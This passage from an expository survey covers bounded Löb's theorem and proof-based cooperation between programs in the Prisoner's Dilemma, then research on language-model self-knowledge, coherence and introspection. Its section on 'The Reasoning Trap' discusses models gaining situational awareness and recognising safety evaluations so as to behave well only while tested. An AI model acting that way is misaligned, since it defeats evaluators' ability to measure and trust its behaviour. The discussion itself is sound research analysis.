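Duclaux and colleagues work with a particular version of Peano arithmetic and do not need the assumption about abbreviations. They also replace the last assumption with a weaker one that they can prove, namely that the length of the verification is at most a polynomial in ℓ of degree 16. The proof takes up about 96,000 lines of their Lean code.

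The theorem still holds under these limits because the reasoning behind it is short. Like the original derivation of Löb's theorem, it has a fixed number of steps. It has to mention the limit k, but in binary this takes only 20 digits for a limit of a million and 40 for a limit of a trillion. The proofs that T has to verify are no longer than some power of the logarithm of k. Raising that length to the 16th power gives a larger power of the logarithm, but k exceeds any such power once it is large enough.

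The guarantee may hold only when the limit k is enormous. If k is 2¹²⁸, its base-2 logarithm is 128, and 128¹⁶ is 2¹¹², which is less than k. But if k is 2⁶⁴, the same calculation gives 64¹⁶, or 2⁹⁶, which is more than k. These figures leave out constants and further factors, and a proof may be shorter than the bound, but no computer could search through all proofs of up to 2¹²⁸ symbols.

### Cooperation through proof

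For some sentences, an agent can prove "if I prove this, it is true" because its own program makes that implication true. In Duclaux and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does.

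Suppose now that the players submit programs, and that each program can read the other before choosing. Moshe Tennenholtz studied such games in 2004. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can cooperate with its copy, but not with a program that differs from it in some trivial way. A more flexible program, DupocBot, searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. ("Dupoc" stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation".)

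When DupocBot plays a copy of itself, each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. It may seem that such a proof would have to describe an endless series of searches, so that both programs would give up and defect. But for large k they cooperate:

1. Let φ[k] be "DupocBot with limit k cooperates with its copy".
2. If φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, each program finds it and cooperates, so φ[k] is true.
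3. This follows from the text of the program, so T proves Provₖ(φ[k]) → φ[k] for every k.
4. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols whenever k is large enough.
5. Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

Line 3 doesn't require the programs to believe that T is sound. The implication holds because finding the proof causes them to cooperate, just as the believer in the rheumatism cure is cured by believing in it. Ahrenbach mentions earlier work with no limit on proof length, in which agents also cooperate because Löb's theorem holds for them.

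If T is sound, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A player who replaced their copy with a program that defects would get 0 instead of 2, so neither player has a reason to switch.

The same reasoning can guarantee a bad outcome. A program called CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. If two copies play each other with a large enough limit on proof length, both defect, because a proof that they will defect would make them defect.

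Another program defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". Duclaux and colleagues prove that, for large enough limits on its proof search, this program defects against every program, contrary to the 2022 claim by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. If the program defects, "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect" is true because "I cooperate" is false. A proof that the program defects would therefore lead it to defect, and by the bounded version of Löb's theorem it finds a proof of the sentence. By the same argument, a dam controller that opened a gate whenever it proved "if I leave this gate shut, the water will go over the top" would open the gate even in a drought.

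Proving that a search has failed is harder than proving that one has succeeded. Suppose a program searches for a proof in T, at most k symbols long, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If T is sound, the program finds no such proof and defects, just as the agent with a million steps finds no proof of a true sentence about its own search. A sound T therefore can't always prove, within the same limit, what a program does after its search fails. Negative introspection (knowing that one doesn't know something) is similarly harder than positive introspection (knowing that one does).

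This leaves the outcome of some games unknown. Suppose DupocBot, which searches for proofs of up to k symbols, plays a program that searches with the same limit for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot. The program defects if it finds a proof and otherwise cooperates. Since DupocBot is not CupodBot, the program's search fails and it cooperates. But DupocBot will cooperate only if it can prove, within its own limit, that the program's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that finding such a proof would also settle the open question about short proofs of consistency, so nobody yet knows whether DupocBot cooperates.

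## Language models as reasoners about themselves

DupocBot can reason about its own behaviour because its program is a short text that can serve as a premise. A large language model, a program trained to predict text and usually trained further to answer questions, has no comparable text. It has to get its premises about itself from its training data, the current conversation, or its own internal activity.

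Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: The Reasoning Trap* that models will learn more about themselves as their logical reasoning improves. They are concerned about situational awareness, in which a system understands that it is an AI and how people train, test and use it. A model that could recognise a safety test might behave well only during the test.

### From valid rules to self-knowledge

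The argument has four steps:

1. An inference rule that is valid for premises about the outside world is also valid for premises about the reasoner.
2. So a general improvement in a model's reasoning about the world also improves its reasoning about itself.
3. Language models already have some premises about themselves, such as that they are AI systems.
4. So a model that reasons better derives more about itself, and a large enough improvement raises its situational awareness.

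Line 1 is correct, because validity depends only on the form of an inference. But line 2 is about how well a model uses the rules. Sahoo and colleagues support it by noting that the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, process text on every subject. Sharing weights could let an improvement on one subject carry over to another, but it doesn't guarantee this. The model's output also depends on the words in the text, so it can apply a rule reliably to one subject and unreliably to another.

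Reasoning about oneself can involve circular sentences, so skill with ordinary premises may not be enough. Circular sentences can still be consistent. For example, "the second sentence is false" and "both sentences are true" refer to each other, but they are consistent only if the first is true and the second is false. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) compares solvable circular groups of sentences with matched groups that are not circular. Four language models called the circular groups inconsistent 31 percentage points more often than the matched groups.

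The premises in line 3 may also be false. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. In most cases it answered that it had none. A model with this false belief could validly infer that nobody can make its answers more random by raising its temperature. Better reasoning would not correct the belief, and would lead the model to more false conclusions based on it.

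Some of the inferences in *The Reasoning Trap* are not valid. One of its examples of deduction concludes that a conversation is probably a safety evaluation because safety evaluations involve increasingly sensitive questions and this conversation follows the same pattern. The conclusion does not follow, because the premises leave open how many other conversations also follow that pattern.

Whether the conclusion is likely depends on how common evaluations are. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 conversations are evaluations, and that the questions become more sensitive in 90% of evaluations and 10% of ordinary conversations. Then the questions become more sensitive in 90 evaluations and 990 ordinary conversations, so a conversation where this happens has only about an 8% chance of being an evaluation. A model that learned to reason this way would give up the conclusion. The proof of line 4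 assumes that better reasoning never removes a conclusion. This is true when better reasoning means adding valid rules, but correcting invalid rules can remove conclusions.

A better reasoner might still find more reliable signs that it is being evaluated, so a weaker version of the argument is plausible. Sahoo and colleagues conclude only that no general method can improve a model's reasoning about the world while provably preventing any improvement in its reasoning about itself. They do not claim that current models are dangerously aware of their situation. How much a particular model knows about itself depends on whether it draws the consequences of what it accepts and whether it has accurate information to start from, and researchers have tried to measure both.

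### Accepting the consequences of an answer

Someone who says that Paris is the capital of France cannot then consistently deny that Paris is in France. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls such commitments epistemic obligations.

To test whether a model follows the rules of valid inference, we have to decide what its beliefs are. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently in two sessions. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) therefore assigns weights to possible worlds. One statement then entails another to a degree, which is 100% minus the total weight of the worlds where the first is true and the second is false. Ordinary entailment requires a degree of 100%. If worlds where Paris is the capital of France but not in France had a total weight of 5%, "Paris is the capital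 of France" would entail "Paris is in France" to a degree of 95%.

Models can be inconsistent even about very short inferences. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 350 families of reworded logic questions. GPT-5.4's consistency was 86% for propositional logic and 84% for fallacies involving "if", but only 50% for nested negations. Prompting it to write out its reasoning had little effect. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) identifies one way such errors arise. A model may swap the names in a relation without reversing the relation itself. When asked where A is relative to B, for example, it might correctly find that B is north of A and then answer that A is north of B.

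An inconsistency between a model's answers doesn't show which one is wrong. Reviewers of clinical trials judge the risk of bias by answering a list of smaller questions, and fixed rules turn those answers into a verdict. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) compares the verdicts that models gave directly with the verdicts that the rules produced from the models' answers to the smaller questions. In one of the five areas that reviewers assess, GPT 5.1's rule-based verdict was right in 196 of the 287 cases where exactly one of the two verdicts was right. In the other four areas combined, its direct verdict was right in 883 of 932 such cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern less strongly. Always following the rules would have made GPT 5.1's verdicts consistent with its answers to the smaller questions, but more of the verdicts would have been wrong.

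Probabilities allow a finer test. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models to forecast stock returns and calculated how much a bookie could be certain of winning from them. Each model saw a stock's returns for the previous 60 days and gave probabilities that the next day's return would fall into each of four ranges, and into combinations of those ranges. It answered each of the 14 questions in a separate session.

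In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, which add up to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 to the combined range. A bookie can exploit this by betting at the model's probabilities on each separate range and against the combined range. If each winning bet pays a third of a dollar, the bookie gains about 1.1 cents whatever the stock does.

The most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, would have lost about 0.2 cents on average for each dollar staked, while Mistral Small 3.2 would have lost about 20 cents. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors from 0.197 to 0.216, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. Incoherence increased when Andrews and Sarkar added questions linking two stocks or several days, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold.

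The test requires no hard computation, such as factoring a 600-digit number, that would excuse an agent for missing a consequence. Four probabilities, one for each range, determine the answers to all 14 questions. The test is difficult because a model must reach the same four probabilities in every session without seeing its earlier answers. Andrews and Sarkar note that their test measures only a model's responses, which may not correspond to its beliefs, if it has any.

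Language models follow some laws of probability well. One such law is that "A and B" cannot be more likely than A alone, which people often violate in psychology experiments. According to *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never violated it on an English test, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%. But when tested on whether their estimates move in the right direction as a relevant factor gets stronger, all five models got the direction wrong in 28 to 33% of cases.

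Exact coherence can be very rare in language models. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tests four inequalities that relate a model's confidence in a statement to its confidence given a second statement. No model satisfied all four for more than 0.206% of the statement pairs in any subject area. The tolerance was only one part in a hundred million, so the result is a reason to measure how far a model is from coherence, not only whether it is coherent.

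### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model can describe itself accurately without introspection. For example, it may call itself a language model because its training data included that description. Researchers therefore look for privileged access, which a model has if it can obtain information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence cannot.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, developed a test for self-knowledge in language models. They train one model to predict properties of its own answers, and train a second model on the same data to predict the first model's answers. If the first model predicts itself better than the second does, it must be using something that the training data did not contain. They found this advantage for some short answers, but not for predictions about whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway the model. For some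 properties of longer answers, the models did no better than always guessing the most common behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models might simulate themselves, producing an answer internally and then identifying the property they were asked about. The earlier agent with a million steps answered questions about its own beliefs in much the same way. A language model does a limited amount of computation before it produces its next word, so it may be unable to work out a long answer internally before describing it.

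In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song and Mahowald (2025) used a stricter comparison without special training. A model's knowledge of grammar shows in the directly measurable probabilities it gives to strings of words. They asked 21 open-source models questions such as whether a sentence was grammatical, then checked whether each model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. They found no sign of privileged access. If a model's answers match the other model's probabilities just as well, the two may simply have learned similar things about language.

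Several later studies also find that models have no advantage in predicting themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was only 0.24 even when the models saw the exact test questions, and 0.19 when they saw a record of their own past behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, predicted the other models' rates with a correlation of 0.28.

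Some of the evidence is positive. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much a model's explanation of an answer helps other models predict the first model's behavior in related cases. The model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. Some models might have had this advantage because they could use their own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any, had it too.

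*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) also reports that models have an advantage in predicting themselves. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items of four kinds. A model has to predict one of the first ten words of its answer, predict which option it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning, identify which version of a question produced one of its answers, or guess a secret word from clues written by another copy of itself. Models have to make their predictions without writing out their reasoning. Scores for predicting a word ranged from 38% for Hermes 4 405B to 60% for Llama 3.3 70B. Overall, models did better on themselves than other models did on them (p = 0.021).

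Naphade and colleagues also tested GPT 5.2 on the dilemmas. Its prediction of what it would choose after reasoning was closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answer was. They call this definitive evidence that models have access to their long-term behaviour, but the improvement could have a simpler cause. Suppose a model chooses option A 70% of the time after reasoning, and its immediate answer gives A a probability of 95%. On the measure they use, the distance between the two is about 0.32. A prediction of 50% is only about 0.08 away, although it contains no information about the model. So a prompt that only made GPT 5.2 less confident could produce the same improvement.

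One possible explanation for much of this evidence is that models can run through a short answer of their own but have no general knowledge of their tendencies. However, the tests used different models, from ones with 8 billion weights to commercial systems like GPT 5.2, so it is too early to rule out other explanations.

### Detecting an injected concept

Comparing a model with an outside observer does not reveal what happens inside the model. Lindsey (2026, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*) altered the internal activity of Claude models and tested whether the models could detect the change. To represent "all caps", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text) for a passage in capital letters and subtracted those for a control passage. Lindsey then injected the concept by adding this difference to the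 model's activations during another task.

Researchers told the model in a prompt that they might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported something related to loudness or shouting, before its own text could have revealed the injected concept. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the injection had the right strength and was at the best place in the network. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), they almost never reported an injection when there was none.

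In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's answer as if the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its report therefore depended on its earlier internal activity as well as the text, and changing that activity could make the model wrong about what it had intended.

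In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found a similar effect in a Qwen model and a Llama model, using 821 concepts. Qwen reported no injections in 30 control trials, and Llama reported none in 50. But both models often detected an injection and then named the wrong concept, so detection apparently doesn't require identifying the concept.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether the models detect injections at all. When every trial is either normal or has an injection, a model can succeed by detecting only that something is unusual. The researchers added a third kind of trial, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B passed the original test, but they labelled many of these trials as injections. Given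 a separate option for manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

This weakens the claim that the models recognise injections as such. It doesn't show that the models' reports are independent of their internal states, because in an injection trial the text is ordinary and only the activations are unusual. Singh and colleagues accept that the original test requires privileged access, and do not conclude that models cannot introspect. They could not repeat the test on Lindsey's models, because researchers outside Anthropic cannot access those models' activations. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable Claude models in Lindsey's experiments, did best, so newer ones may have different success rates.

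Singh and colleagues have a stronger objection to experiments that ask a model to predict labels computed from its own activations. In one experiment, the labels show whether a model relies more on what it learned in training or on contradictory information in the prompt. Llama-3-70B and Gemma-3-27B chose the correct label out of three 42 to 54% of the time. A simple classifier given only representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50 to 57% of the time. The labels could therefore be guessed from the names, without any information about how the model handled the conflict.

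### What counts as introspection

Comșa and Shanahan accept a report as introspective if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped cause it. In one of their examples, Gemini correctly inferred from its consistent, unsurprising recent answers that its temperature was low. They consider this a minimal case of introspection. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a reply by Song and others, who found that a different model could judge the temperature equally well from the same text. Their model's reports also followed the style of the text, even when the style did not match the actual temperature.

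Other definitions exclude this case, but they disagree about a model that predicts its answer by simulating itself.

| Source | What makes a self-report introspective | Can self-simulation be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | It is accurate, and the state it describes helped to cause it | Yes |
| Naphade and colleagues | It accurately predicts the model's behaviour without written reasoning | Yes |
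| Song and Mahowald | It matches the model's own internal knowledge better than that of a nearly identical model | Yes, if it gives this advantage |
| Lindsey | It is accurate, the state caused it by an internal route, and the model represents that state | No |
| Singh and colleagues | It depends on internal states that the input does not reveal, and on a representation of those states | No |

The last requirement is hard to test. Singh and colleagues point out that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever one of its internal values exceeded a threshold. It would detect many injections without representing its own state as altered. Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence that Claude has such representations.

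The introspection axioms do not restrict how an agent forms beliefs about its own beliefs. A model could detect injected concepts perfectly and still be wrong about what it believes, since an injected concept such as "all caps" is not a belief.

### Success rates and axioms

As a rough comparison, we can treat an injected concept as the thing the model is supposed to know about itself. Positive introspection would require a correct report in every trial with an injection, but Opus 4.1 gives one in only about one in five. The counterpart of negative introspection is a denial in every trial without an injection. Opus 4.1 is almost always right in these trials, but so is any program that always answers "no". If half the trials had an injection, Opus 4.1 would be right about 60% of the time, which is better than chance but far below the 100% an axiom would require.

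Exceptions matter because proofs apply the axioms repeatedly. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of accepting each one-step consequence of what it already accepts, independently of the others. Its chance of accepting every step in a chain of 20 is then about 36%. An agent whose beliefs always satisfy distribution accepts the last sentence as surely as the first. Results that assume such an agent may therefore be misleading about a model that accepts each step 95% of the time.

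The philosopher G. E. Moore observed that it is absurd to assert "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although the sentence could easily be true. In symbols, the sentence is p ∧ ¬Bp. An agent that believes it believes p and also believes that it doesn't believe p, like Smullyan's "peculiar" reasoners. If the agent has positive introspection, it also believes that it believes p, so its beliefs are inconsistent. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) notes that consistency without positive introspection is not enough to make the sentence unbelievable. A language model that rejects such sentences might therefore seem to have positive introspection.

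In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, on Moore's sentences about 200 subjects. A character called Robin sincerely asserted each sentence, and the models judged whether what she said made sense. Overall, the models accepted Moore's sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. When Robin was reading the first half of the sentence aloud from a worksheet, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points if the models reasoned before answering and by 40 if they didn't.

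But the models did not seem to work this out from what Robin believes. Suppose that her evidence supports p but she believes that p is false. When asked what she could say, the models said she could assert only that p is false, but when asked who might say "p, but I don't believe it", they included a speaker in the same position. The Qwen models and Haiku also named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models were applying a rule they remembered about the paradox. A model can do that without positive introspection, and the questions were about Robin's beliefs, not the model's own.
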